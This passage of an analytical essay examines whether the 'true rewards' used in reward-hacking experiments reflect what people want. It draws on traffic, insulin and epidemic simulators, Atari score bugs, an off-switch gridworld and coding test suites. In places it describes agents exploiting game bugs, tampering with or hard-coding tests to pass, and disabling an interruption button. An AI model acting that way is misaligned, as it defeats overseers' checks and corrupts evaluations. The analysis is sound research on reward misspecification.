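No experimenter compares all stochastic policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies, every reward function has another that is unhackable relative to it and is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that the original statement left out, which is that the visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. They lie on one line in the two-route example, where testing only a few values of $p$ does not change the slopes. In the three-outcome example, removing the gamble is enough to make T and U agree. Without the gamble, even a T that gave 4 points to both the slow trip and the stuck one would be unhackable.

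Restricting the policies helps T more than P. Training on P moves through a continuous range of policies and can exploit any reversal along the way. The experimenter uses T to score only the final policies and any baseline. If there are twenty policies, they form 190 pairs, and T is good enough if it reverses none of them. However, the theorem guarantees only that some suitable T exists, and the experimenter has to write T before knowing which policies training will produce.

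P and U can also be hackable even when P and T are unhackable and T and U are unhackable. Suppose P counts the attic and the bedroom, T counts all three rooms, and U, what the owner cares about, counts only the bedroom and the kitchen. If the robot can only choose which rooms to clean, P and T are unhackable, and so are T and U. But a robot that switches from cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic raises P from 0 to 1 and lowers U from 1 to 0, while T stays at 1. The experimenter sees the proxy reward rise with no drop in T, and misses the loss in U.

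Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts every reversal, even those involving behaviour that scores badly on the proxy and extremely well on the true reward. Training on the proxy is unlikely to discover such behaviour. Their example is a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They also stress that hacking won't necessarily occur just because a pair of rewards is hackable. Likewise, a T that is hackable with respect to U may still rank the policies in a particular experiment correctly.

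### Attributes missing from T

The theorem on stochastic policies doesn't show how much people lose in a reversal, and the loss could be tiny. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a model in which the loss can grow without limit. The state of the world is a list of attributes that people value, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot optimises an objective that includes only some of the attributes. If it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower one further to gain more of an included attribute.

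They illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. To apply this to an experiment, let P include revenue and engagement, and let T also include diversity. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts from the invented values in the top row:

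| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | P | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Best for U | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Best for P | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising P raises T from 12 to 14.1 and lowers U from 18 to 14.1. The experimenter would report that training on P had helped, even though T includes one of the two attributes that the system destroyed.

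Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss becomes arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, the feasible states above any given level of utility must form a compact set, so that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns combined with rising costs are enough to produce this. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the table, the floor of zero limits the loss.

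Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that compactness is too weak a condition because it can hold where optimisation does no harm. In Neth's example, people value the sum of $x$ and $y$, the proxy includes only $x$, and resources limit $2^x+2^y$ to 20. Optimising the proxy leads to about $x=4.25$ and $y=0$. If both attributes start at 3, utility falls from 6 to 4.25, but if both start at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25. Neth also objects that the condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, although proxies can fail for those functions too.

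Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute omitted from the proxy is currently above its minimum and every feasible state that reduces it to the minimum is worse than the current one. Under this condition, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. The result does not show how long that takes.

Nobody optimises the true reward T, so its omissions don't directly cause losses in the attributes it leaves out. Training on the proxy P reduces the attributes that P omits, but T measures the loss only in those it includes, so damage to attributes that both omit stays hidden. Shared omissions are likely when an experimenter makes P by altering one term of T, as Pan and colleagues did, because P then omits whatever T omits.

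Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a proxy can match utility exactly as long as the omitted attributes stay at their starting values. An incomplete T can therefore compare two policies correctly if they differ only in attributes that it includes and weights properly.

### Correlation under a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues consider unhackability too restrictive to describe real proxies. In their definition, P must have a positive correlation $r$ with T across the states and actions that a base policy visits, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for P earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. The correlation requirement excludes absurd proxies such as the negative of T. A mediocre result doesn't count as hacking if it still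 improves on the base policy.

By this looser standard, T is a reasonable stand-in for U if the two have a positive correlation $b$ in ordinary behaviour. T misleads when it puts a policy above the base policy and U puts it below. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much true reward a policy gains over the base policy $\pi_0$. With T and U substituted, the bound is

$$\frac{J_U(\pi)-J_U(\pi_0)}{\sigma_U}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{b}\left(\frac{J_T(\pi)-J_T(\pi_0)}{\sigma_T}-\sqrt{(1-b^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

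The returns here are on the scale of a single step, and $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_U$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the base policy's:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}$$

Here $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Dividing by the base policy's share gives heavy weight to shifts towards situations that are rare under the base policy.

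Suppose a car stands still 20% of the time under the base policy and 50% under the new one, and the two policies otherwise behave alike. Then $\chi^2$ is about 0.56. At $b=0.9$, T has to rise by 0.33 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any rise in U. If the car instead stands still only 1% of the time under the base policy, $\chi^2$ is about 24 and T has to rise by 2.1 standard deviations.

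If the new policy does something that the base policy never does, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Liu and colleagues explain that a correlation under the base policy doesn't constrain the reward in situations that policy never visits, so the worst case there is arbitrarily bad. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the bound provides almost no assurance about the parked car.

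Experiments on reward hacking usually report falls in T, and the bound also applies to them. Reversing the signs of both rewards leaves their correlation unchanged, so a fall in T guarantees a fall in U if it exceeds $\sqrt{(1-b^2)\chi^2}$ standard deviations. For a change in behaviour of size $\chi^2$, T can fall by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations. The fall therefore has to exceed 44% of this maximum when $b=0.9$, and 87% when $b=0.5$.

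Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method that maximises P minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. In the traffic simulator, the base policy had a true reward of −2,280. Training on P alone lowered it to −57,380, while training with the best penalty raised it to −1,150. They also prove that the method can't always guarantee an improvement, because in some environments no policy makes the bound positive even though some policy beats the base policy on both rewards. All these gains are measured by T, and they found that T itself could be hacked in their language-model environment.

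### How correlations combine

An experimenter can measure the correlation between the proxy P and the "true reward" T, but whether P is a reasonable proxy for what people want depends on its correlation with the intended objective U. Dubrovskiy (2022), in *Quasi-triangle inequality for absolute correlation distance*, notes that high correlation isn't transitive, so P and U may be uncorrelated even if P correlates with T and T with U.

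*When is correlation transitive* derives the exact limits. Rescale P, T and U so that each has mean zero and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. If P and T correlate at $a$, and T and U at $b$, then

$$P=aT+\sqrt{1-a^2}\,E_P\qquad\text{and}\qquad U=bT+\sqrt{1-b^2}\,E_U$$

$E_P$ is the part of P that T doesn't account for, and $E_U$ is the part of U that T doesn't account for. Both are uncorrelated with T and have standard deviation 1. Multiplying the two equations and averaging gives

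$$\mathrm{corr}(P,U)=ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;\mathrm{corr}(E_P,E_U)$$

A correlation can't be lower than −1, so

$$\mathrm{corr}(P,U)\ge ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

For $a=b=0.9$, the lowest possible correlation is $0.81-0.19=0.62$. For $a=b=0.7$, it is $0.49-0.51=-0.02$. With positive correlations, the bound is above zero only if $a^2+b^2>1$.

| P and T | T and U | Lowest possible P and U | P and U if the leftovers are unrelated |
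|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 |

When $a$ and $b$ are both 0.7, P can qualify as a proxy for T, and T as a proxy for U, without P qualifying as a proxy for U. This worst case requires the leftover parts $E_P$ and $E_U$ to be perfectly negatively correlated. If nothing else is known about the three variables, the product $ab$ is a better guess for the correlation between P and U.

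In practice, we often know something about how P and U are related. In traffic, P rewards speed even where driving faster doesn't shorten anyone's commute, and U includes safety, which commute time doesn't capture. Speed and safety tend to conflict, which would lower the correlation between P and U below $ab$.

Nobody can measure $b$, and even the correlation between P and T is hard to obtain when T is hidden from the designer. Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to set this correlation, so they tried several values and kept the ones that gave the best worst-case results, which ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood glucose. If P and T really correlated at only 0.3, T and U would have to correlate above 0.95 to guarantee a positive correlation between P and U.

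Liu and colleagues also sharpen the bound on the gain in true reward. If T rises by $g$ standard deviations, the worst possible change in U, also in standard deviations, is

$$b\,g-\sqrt{1-b^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

This is the chain formula again, with the change in behaviour in place of P and $g/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ in place of $a$. If $b=0.9$ and the car goes from standing still 1% of the time to 50% of the time, T could rise by two standard deviations while U falls by 0.16 standard deviations.

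All of these correlations describe the base policy and may fail after optimisation. A correlation depends on how much an attribute varies in ordinary behaviour, which can differ greatly from how much people care about it. Suppose U is the sum of T and a safety term. Under the base policy, T and the safety term are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1; safety varies little because accidents are rare. T and U then correlate at 0.995. If a trained policy raises T by 1 and lowers safety by 5, U falls by 4 despite the near-perfect correlation. Neth argues that such failures should be expected in general, because optimising a proxy drives the features it omits towards their minimum.

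### What an approximate T costs

If the written reward T only approximates the intended objective U, it is no longer guaranteed to rank every pair of policies as U does. It still ranks two policies correctly if the difference between their returns under T is large enough relative to the error in T. Suppose T and U are on the same scale and never differ by more than $c$ at any step, and returns are normalized to the scale of a single step. Each policy's return under T is then within $c$ of its return under U, so a policy that scores more than $2c$ higher than another under T also scores higher under U.

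Laidlaw and colleagues warn against assuming that there is a limit to how far the two rewards differ. They find that in many realistic cases of hacking, the difference can be arbitrarily large in some states. An experimenter can still work out how large an error it would take to overturn a given result.

In their traffic experiment, how close T must come to the intended objective depends on which policies are being compared. The policy trained on P alone scores 55,100 points below the base policy on T. That ranking would reverse only if the parked cars brought people some benefit worth more than 55,100 points that T leaves out. The best penalised policy beats the base policy by 1,130 points, so an error slightly larger than that would be enough to reverse the result. The best chi-squared penalty beats the best penalty based on KL divergence, another common measure, by only 100 points. A T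 that leaves out a minor cost of driving could therefore be good enough to show that a policy hacked its reward but too crude to show which remedy works better.

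## What designers put into the true reward and what they leave out

How far T falls short of U depends on what the experimenters include in T and how they weight each part. Some of these decisions are about measurement, such as when to start timing a commute. Others are value judgements, and two research groups can make them differently for the same simulator. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes that in practice the correct reward function is "rarely clear", although much reinforcement learning work takes it as given.

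### Health and money in the insulin simulator

The insulin simulator models a patient with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Every five minutes, the policy sets an insulin dose based on the last four hours of glucose readings and doses. Too little insulin leaves the patient's glucose high, while too much can cause hypoglycaemia, dangerously low glucose that can put the patient in hospital.

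Pan and colleagues took the viewpoint of a patient with little money and based the true reward on the expected cost of treatment. They priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit for hypoglycaemia at $1,350. Their proxy was a measure of health risk from medical research. Larger networks trained on this proxy reduced the patient's risk, but they used more insulin and the treatment cost more. The higher cost lowered the true reward, and Pan and colleagues counted this as misalignment.

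Laidlaw and colleagues nearly swap the two roles. Their true reward is a standard measure of health risk, and their proxy prioritises the monetary cost of insulin. Training on the proxy alone lowered the true reward from −72,600 under the base policy to −599,000, and the patient's glucose was typically far outside the healthy range.

The two cost functions may be more alike than these descriptions suggest. Laidlaw and colleagues mention only the cost of insulin, but *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, which takes its configurations from both papers, describes the cost proxy as covering hospital visits too. Pan and colleagues say in their text that cost was the true reward. Their summary table gives the objective as minimising health risk, but the same row describes the proxy as "risk in place of cost", which agrees with the text.

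Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues print a formula for each reward and credit both to Pan and colleagues. Let $b$ be the glucose reading in milligrams per decilitre and $u$ the insulin dose. The rewards for one five-minute step are

$$R_{\text{cost}}=-0.32\,u-0.128\cdot\mathbf{1}[b<70]$$

$$R_{\text{health}}=-10\,\Big[3.5506\big((\ln b)^{0.8353}-3.7932\big)\Big]^2-10\,u$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[b<70]$ equals 1 when glucose is below 70 and 0 otherwise. The coefficient 0.128 comes from spreading the hospital bills over time, assuming ten emergency visits for a patient who spends a whole year below 70. If the patient dies, both rewards are −10 trillion instead, so no saving on insulin could outweigh a death.

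The squared part of the health reward is the Magni risk function, which *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) calls an established metric of glycaemic risk. Leaving out the charges for insulin, the two formulas give these penalties:

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Health penalty per step | Cost penalty per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.3 | 0.128 |
| 140 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 280 | 25.0 | 0 |
| 400 | 56.3 | 0 |

The cost reward includes no penalty for high glucose unless the patient dies. Years of high glucose can damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves, and treating that damage is expensive, but one run of the simulator covers only 20 days.

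The health reward also contains judgements. It treats a glucose reading of 400 as exactly as bad as a reading of 50, and someone had to decide how to compare the two. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) says it is difficult to define a precise reward for diabetes treatment because keeping glucose from going too high conflicts with keeping it from going too low. The paper uses one reward that penalises both and a second that penalises only the lows. The health reward above also subtracts 10 points for each unit of insulin, the same as for about 15 minutes at a reading of 180, so it isn't purely a measure of health.

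Two invented treatments show what exchanging the roles does to the term "reward hacking". The full treatment uses 50 units of insulin a day and holds glucose at 140. The sparing treatment uses 30 units and leaves glucose at 280. The formulas give these totals for one day:

| Treatment | Cost reward | Health reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full | −16.00 | −501 |
| Sparing | −9.60 | −7,498 |

A policy that switches from the sparing treatment to the full one is hacking its reward if health is the proxy and cost is the true reward, but if the roles are swapped, the hack is switching from full to sparing. Neither formal definition helps decide which reward is the true one, so the experimenter's choice determines which treatment counts as the failure. When two reward functions are hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, each is hackable with respect to the other. The correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues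 require is also the same whichever reward is called true.

In the insulin simulator, the cost proxy conflicts with the patient's health even without a loophole. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* observes that in most known cases of reward hacking, the proxy gives too much reward to bad behaviour. But the simulator's cost proxy also penalises the treatments that are best for the patient's health, because they cost money.

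The choice of T can also determine what simulated people want. Both *Repairing Reward Functions* and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues study methods that learn from human preferences, but many of their experiments simulate those preferences by choosing whichever of two runs scores higher on T. A simulated patient whose preferences come from the cost reward would usually rather spend the day with glucose at 280 than pay $6.40 for more insulin. Pan and colleagues point out that some real patients ration insulin because they can't afford it, but those patients presumably still want to be healthy, whereas the cost reward treats high glucose as harmless. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* trains a safe policy on the Magni risk function and simulates patients' preferences separately, with labels from −1 to +1 for how well an action fits the patient's goal.

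### The political cost of restrictions

In the epidemic simulator, the policy plays a government that can raise, lower or keep its level of restrictions each day, on a five-level scale from 0 to 4. Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020) introduced the simulator in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*. Their reward mainly penalises critically ill patients beyond the hospital's capacity and strict restrictions, the latter as a stand-in for economic harm. A smaller penalty discourages frequent changes. They call their scale for the economic cost of each level "arbitrary" and say that policy makers would replace it with real economic costs.

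The original designers' reward covers health and the economy but has no term for politics. Pan and colleagues added a political term to their true reward and left it out of their proxy, so their proxy covers the same two concerns as the original reward.

The larger networks trained on this proxy tightened restrictions sooner than the smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues still judged the policy misaligned, because restrictions without clear signs of infection might provoke public unrest.

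A toy calculation shows how much this verdict depends on the weight of the political term. Suppose that, compared with a policy that waits, the early policy gains 4 points on health and the economy together and loses 6 points on political cost. If political points have weight $w$, the change in T is

$$\Delta T=4-6w$$

The early policy is hacking its reward only if $w$ exceeds 2/3. In the same epidemic, it improves T by 1 point at $w=0.5$ and lowers T by 2 points at $w=1$.

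The formula that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues print for the true reward gives the political term a weight of 10. It applies only when the government raises restrictions by one level while fewer than 0.5% of the population are infected, critically ill or dead. If $\rho$ is that share, the charge is

$$10\left(\frac{0.005-\rho}{0.005}\right)^2$$

The other terms of the formula show how large this charge is:

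| Event | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Raising restrictions one level with nobody infected | 10 |
| Raising restrictions one level with 0.25% infected | 2.5 |
| Raising restrictions one level with 0.5% or more infected | 0 |
| One day at the strictest level | 0.1 |
| One day with 1% of the population critically ill | 0.1 |

The table omits a further penalty of 0.02 for any one-level change in restrictions. Tightening restrictions by one level before anyone is infected is therefore penalized as much as 100 days of the strictest lockdown, or as much as having 1% of the population critically ill for 100 days. Most epidemiologists would probably reject that weighting, though a government might accept it.

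The political term could account for a large part of the hacking that experimenters report. In Laidlaw and colleagues' version of the experiment, the base policy scored about −12.3 on T and the policy trained on the proxy alone scored −29.6. Under the printed formula, raising restrictions twice before the first infection would lower T by 20 points, more than the 17.3-point gap between the two policies. If the political term had a weight of 1 instead of 10, the same choice would lower T by 2. The published totals don't separate the political term from the rest, so readers can't tell whether the trained policy also did worse on health and the economy.

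The formula also leaves out some things that a measure of political or health outcomes would normally include. Its political term penalizes the government for raising restrictions but not for keeping them, so a government that imposed a lockdown during a surge and never lifted it would incur no political penalty. Yet *Repairing Reward Functions* describes the hacking policy as one that keeps restrictions high when infection rates are low, which the political term doesn't penalize. Deaths have no penalty of their own either. The health term counts people who are critically ill on a given day, so the penalty for a patient stops when the patient dies. Deaths do enter the political term, where they reduce the penalty for imposing new restrictions.

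Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' second ground-truth reward for the epidemic uses the same formula without the political term. A policy that keeps intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early counts as a success under this reward. The researchers summarise the reward as encouraging strict lockdowns even when few people are infected. But the formula penalises every level of restriction above the lowest, so their summary describes how a policy might respond to the reward rather than what the reward contains.

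### What the traffic reward counts

Traffic leaves less room for dispute, since hardly anyone wants cars to stop on the ramp permanently. But the papers don't all describe the same true reward. Pan and colleagues' T combines commute time with acceleration, which they include because of carbon emissions. One of their proxies puts too little weight on lane changes, so the corresponding T must penalise those as well. Laidlaw and colleagues describe T as commute time alone. Liu and colleagues' version also counts following distance.

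Safety is mostly missing from T. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Laidlaw and colleagues mention a collision penalty when they describe it, and Liu and colleagues' version gives following distance only a tenth of the weight of commute time. A penalty on acceleration discourages some dangerous driving, but it also discourages the hard braking that prevents a crash.

T leaves out fairness between drivers because it is a simple mean of trip times. In the earlier twenty-car example, T therefore ranks making one driver wait (a seven-minute trip, against 80 seconds for everyone else) above normal merging. Averaging the squares of the trip times would put more weight on long delays and reverse the ranking, with normal merging scoring 10,000 and the long wait 14,900, where lower is better. Both versions measure commute time, and a traffic engineer could defend either.

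The true reward also depends on whom it averages over. *Repairing Reward Functions* describes T as the mean commute time of all vehicles, so a bus with forty passengers counts as much as a car with one, and an ambulance counts as much as a delivery van. Pedestrians and people who live beside the road don't count at all.

A true reward can include a term for safety and still handle safety badly. One of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' ground-truth rewards for traffic gives points for driving near a target speed and subtracts points for following too closely or accelerating too much. A collision sets the reward to zero, but the reward for ordinary driving can fall below zero. Suppose every car is travelling at 60% of the target speed, which earns 0.6. The formula penalizes only average acceleration above 0.1, so if the automated cars brake with an average acceleration of 1, they lose 0.9. The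 total is −0.3, which is worse than the score for a crash on that time step. The crash may still reduce the total reward more if it ends the run and the policy loses later rewards.

Details such as thresholds and weights are hard to convey in words. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave a language model a description of each traffic reward, of the kind a careful person might write, and asked it to program the reward. They compared how the program and the ground truth ranked 500 runs of the simulator. The rank correlation was 0.94 for the reward that consists only of mean speed, and 0.27 for the one that combines speed, following distance and acceleration. With a much more detailed description that spelled out the trade-offs, the first correlation rose to 1.00 but the second fell to 0.17. The low figures may partly reflect the model's programming mistakes, but they also suggest that people could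 agree on a description of good traffic and still write rewards that rank policies very differently.

Some designers of traffic experiments don't claim that their rewards capture what people want. An article on Robohub, a robotics news site, presents a set of traffic benchmarks and calls the rewards used in training "proxy rewards". It also directly reports the flow of traffic through a bottleneck, which rose by about 35% when one car in ten was automated.

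### Telling a trade-off from hacking

The experimenters have a good defence against the charge that their true rewards are arbitrary. Pan and colleagues chose simulators in which a designer must balance several aims, as designers do in real life. They present the cost of insulin as what matters to a particular patient, and say only that early restrictions "may" be politically damaging. Kompella and colleagues leave the real values to policy makers. None of them claims to have found the one correct objective, and there may not be one if the people affected disagree.

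The experiments are also informative if both objectives are reasonable. In their insulin experiment, Pan and colleagues found that pursuing lower risk with a larger network makes the treatment more expensive. A doctor or a health insurer would want to know that, whether they care more about risk or expense. Laidlaw and colleagues showed how badly a patient's health can suffer when a policy is optimized only to save money. Both findings would still hold if the labels "true reward" and "proxy" were swapped.

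Calling one objective the "true reward" and another the "proxy" is a judgement about which should take priority. If a policy raises one reasonable objective at the expense of another, "trade-off" is often more accurate than "hacking", which suggests that the policy has defeated the purpose of the reward it was trained on. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the people who favour the proxy would still approve of the policy once they saw what it does.

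People who want fast traffic want everyone to get somewhere, so they wouldn't approve of a car that parks on the ramp. Most people who want cheaper treatment would be alarmed to see a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, so the word "hacking" fits Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin result fairly well. It fits Pan and colleagues' version less well, because a doctor who asked for lower risk would probably be satisfied with a policy that lowers risk but uses more insulin. Many public health officials would also defend a policy that keeps both hospital use and average restrictions down by acting early.

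This distinction affects how to read Pan and colleagues' overall count. T decreased under five of nine proxies, including the insulin proxy and the epidemic proxy that ignores political cost. If these two are trade-offs, three cases of hacking remain, all in traffic, and the number of phase transitions that involve hacking falls from four to three.

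## Exploits found in game scores, hidden performance functions and test suites

The true rewards in the traffic, insulin and epidemic simulators fall short mainly because of what they omit. A true reward can also have a loophole, even if nobody disputes what it should measure. Reward hacking experiments seldom uncover such loopholes because the agent doesn't train on the true reward. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who trained agents on the same kind of function for another purpose, or who later checked a standard's results by hand.

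### The Atari score

Atari games suit reinforcement learning because each has a built-in score. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games using demonstrations and preferences between short clips, without giving the agents the score. They then used the score to judge the agents, because the games provide "well-specified 'true' reward functions". In most of their experiments, a program instead of a person also supplied the preferences, by comparing the points earned in each clip.

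In Q\*bert, one of the nine games, the player hops between platforms. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks directly on the scores of Q\*bert and seven other games, using an evolution strategy. This method makes 798 randomly altered copies of a network, lets each copy play once, and combines the 50 best scorers into the next network.

In one Q\*bert run, the agent completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms started to blink, the game didn't move on to the second level, and the agent gained close to a million points before the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues noticed the bug by watching the agent play but didn't know what caused it.

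The final network played 30 games with slightly different starts. Its mean score was 263,242, with a standard deviation of 433,050, while the next best of the three training runs averaged 16,673. In 22 of the 30 games, the agent failed to exploit the bug and scored low. If those 22 games ended near 10,000 points and the other eight near 960,000, the mean would be about the reported figure, but no single game would have scored close to it. The large standard deviation suggests something odd, but an agent that occasionally plays brilliantly could produce the same spread as one that occasionally triggers a bug.

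In another Q\*bert solution, the agent jumps off the platform when an enemy is next to it, and the enemy follows. The agent loses a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points to win the life back, so it repeats the cycle indefinitely. The rules award those points, so no bug is involved. Whether this counts as an exploit depends on U, for example on whether someone only wants a high score or wants to know if an agent can complete levels.

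*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports that agents playing BattleZone can get stuck in a state where more than 20 hours of random actions neither earn points nor end the game. Elsewhere, the score suddenly turns negative when a counter rolls over, which could put a strong player below a weak one. The researchers found the stuck games by chance and thought other games probably had the same problem.

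Nothing suggests that the agents Ibarz and colleagues trained ever found the Q\*bert bug. If one had, the program that replaced the human would have ranked the clips with blinking platforms higher, and the exploit would have counted as superb play in the final score.

### The halted plane in Riverraid

The game score worked better as a standard in one of Pan and colleagues' experiments with Riverraid, a game in which the player flies a plane over a river. The proxy rewarded a "pacifist run", in which the plane stays alive as long as possible and shoots as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Some agents exploited a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the simulator keeps running. A halted plane survives without firing, so it earns a high proxy reward.

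The game awards points for destroying enemies and passing checkpoints, so a plane that doesn't move or shoot earns none. The bug is therefore visible in the score, because P is high while T is not.

Pan and colleagues' other true reward for Riverraid would probably not have exposed this exploit. That reward is for staying alive for as many frames as possible while moving smoothly, and a motionless plane does both. The pacifist proxy also counts survival time, so it has the same loophole, whereas the game score gives no points for survival alone.

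### The off-switch function

In the off-switch environment of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a robot has to cross a warehouse through a narrow corridor. When it enters a certain tile, the environment has a 50% chance of interrupting it and holding it there until the episode ends, after 100 steps. The robot can press a button to disable the interruption, but reaching the button makes its route longer. Leike and colleagues want the robot to be indifferent to interruption, so it should ignore the button.

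The visible reward encourages the agent to press the button. The direct route earns about 41 points if nothing interrupts the agent and −100 if something does, which averages about −30. Pressing the button to prevent interruption takes only a few extra steps. The hidden performance function therefore equals the visible reward on episodes without interruption, where the detour to the button lowers the score.

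Leike and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their performance function is an imperfect approximation of safe interruptibility, chosen because it is simple to implement. They warn that it can break if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted. Such an agent could press the button whenever an interruption is due and take the direct route otherwise. If the function scores only the episodes with no interruption due, it counts only direct routes and gives the maximum score to an agent that evades every interruption.

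The footnote also includes a warning, with no explanation, that the function can introduce a bias if someone uses it as an objective. One source of bias is the selection of episodes. In the environment's story, the robot has to stop to avoid colliding with other workers. In a real warehouse, interruptions would happen mostly when the corridor was busy, so the remaining episodes would come from quiet periods. A robot trained only on those could learn to drive as if the corridor were always empty. The designers found the weakness in this T by comparing it with the definition they were trying to capture, before any agent had to exploit it.

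Even a well-behaved performance function of this kind measures more than safety. In the environment with the box, an agent that stands still for all 100 steps scores −100, while one that pushes the box irreversibly into a corner scores 35. Leike and colleagues accept such rankings because they want the function to measure how well the agent does the task as well as how safely it behaves.

### Test suites as ground truth for code

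For programming tasks, experimenters usually determine T with tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and check the results. In a typical design, the model can tamper with part of the grading, for example by replacing the function that runs the tests. A solution counts as a hack if it passes the compromised check but fails the full set of tests. Any solution that passes the full set counts as correct, even if it has faults that those tests miss.

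In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built a testbed where coding agents can easily cheat by writing the expected answers into their programs or editing the test files. They held back some tests, which a program that only stored the visible answers would fail. They also used a language model as a judge, checked for edits to the test files, and compared these methods with human review. The judge detected clear cases well, and the held-out tests added very little. However, a policy can learn to fool this kind of judge.

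*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on held-out tests. Its visible tests check each feature of a program separately, and its held-out tests combine the features as a user would. It measures reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. Every frontier agent tested did about as well as possible on the visible tests, but the gap remained, and it was larger for smaller models. The measure assumes that a genuine attempt would also pass the held-out tests. An honest agent that combines the features badly widens the gap as much as one that aims only at the visible tests, so smaller models' larger gaps may partly reflect weaker programming.

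Auditors have studied the test suites of the coding benchmark SWE-bench especially closely. Its problems come from issues that open-source Python projects have already resolved, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The model receives the issue and the old code, and writes a change called a patch. Hidden tests then check that the patch fixes the issue without breaking anything else. In 2024, engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 of the problems, three engineers to each, and kept the 500 that make up SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark measures programming ability rather than hacking, but its tests have the same role as T in coding experiments, so the audits show how many errors can remain in such a standard after expert review.

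### Tests that accept bad code

*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. A complete fix for one issue had to change both a function that makes text safe to display on a web page and the code that uses that function when processing web addresses. The developers' tests checked only the function's output, so a patch that left the address-processing code unchanged passed every test.

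Several research teams have written additional tests and counted how many accepted patches then fail. *UTBoost* (2025) generated tests that revealed weak coverage in 26 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 23 of SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench. *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds tests for relevant code that the old tests never run, then creates plausible but wrong patches and writes tests to catch them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) also reports such counts. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an auditor examines each accepted patch and tries to write a test that it fails but the developers' own patch passes.

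| Audit | Patches accepted by the original tests | Rejected by the new tests |
|---|---|---|
| *UTBoost*, Verified | 584, all on tasks with weak tests | 92 (15.7%) |
| *UTBoost*, Lite | 599, all on tasks with weak tests | 170 (28.4%) |
| *SWE-ABS*, Verified | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |
| *SWE-Proof*, Verified | Total not stated here | 26.8% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable. The *UTBoost* figures cover only tasks with weak tests, about one in twenty of the Verified tasks, so its method would give a much lower error rate across the whole benchmark. *SWE-Proof* counts a patch as wrong if the auditor finds any input on which it behaves differently from the developers' patch. Two competent programmers might handle an unusual input differently when the issue doesn't mention it, so some of the 26.8% may be valid alternatives.

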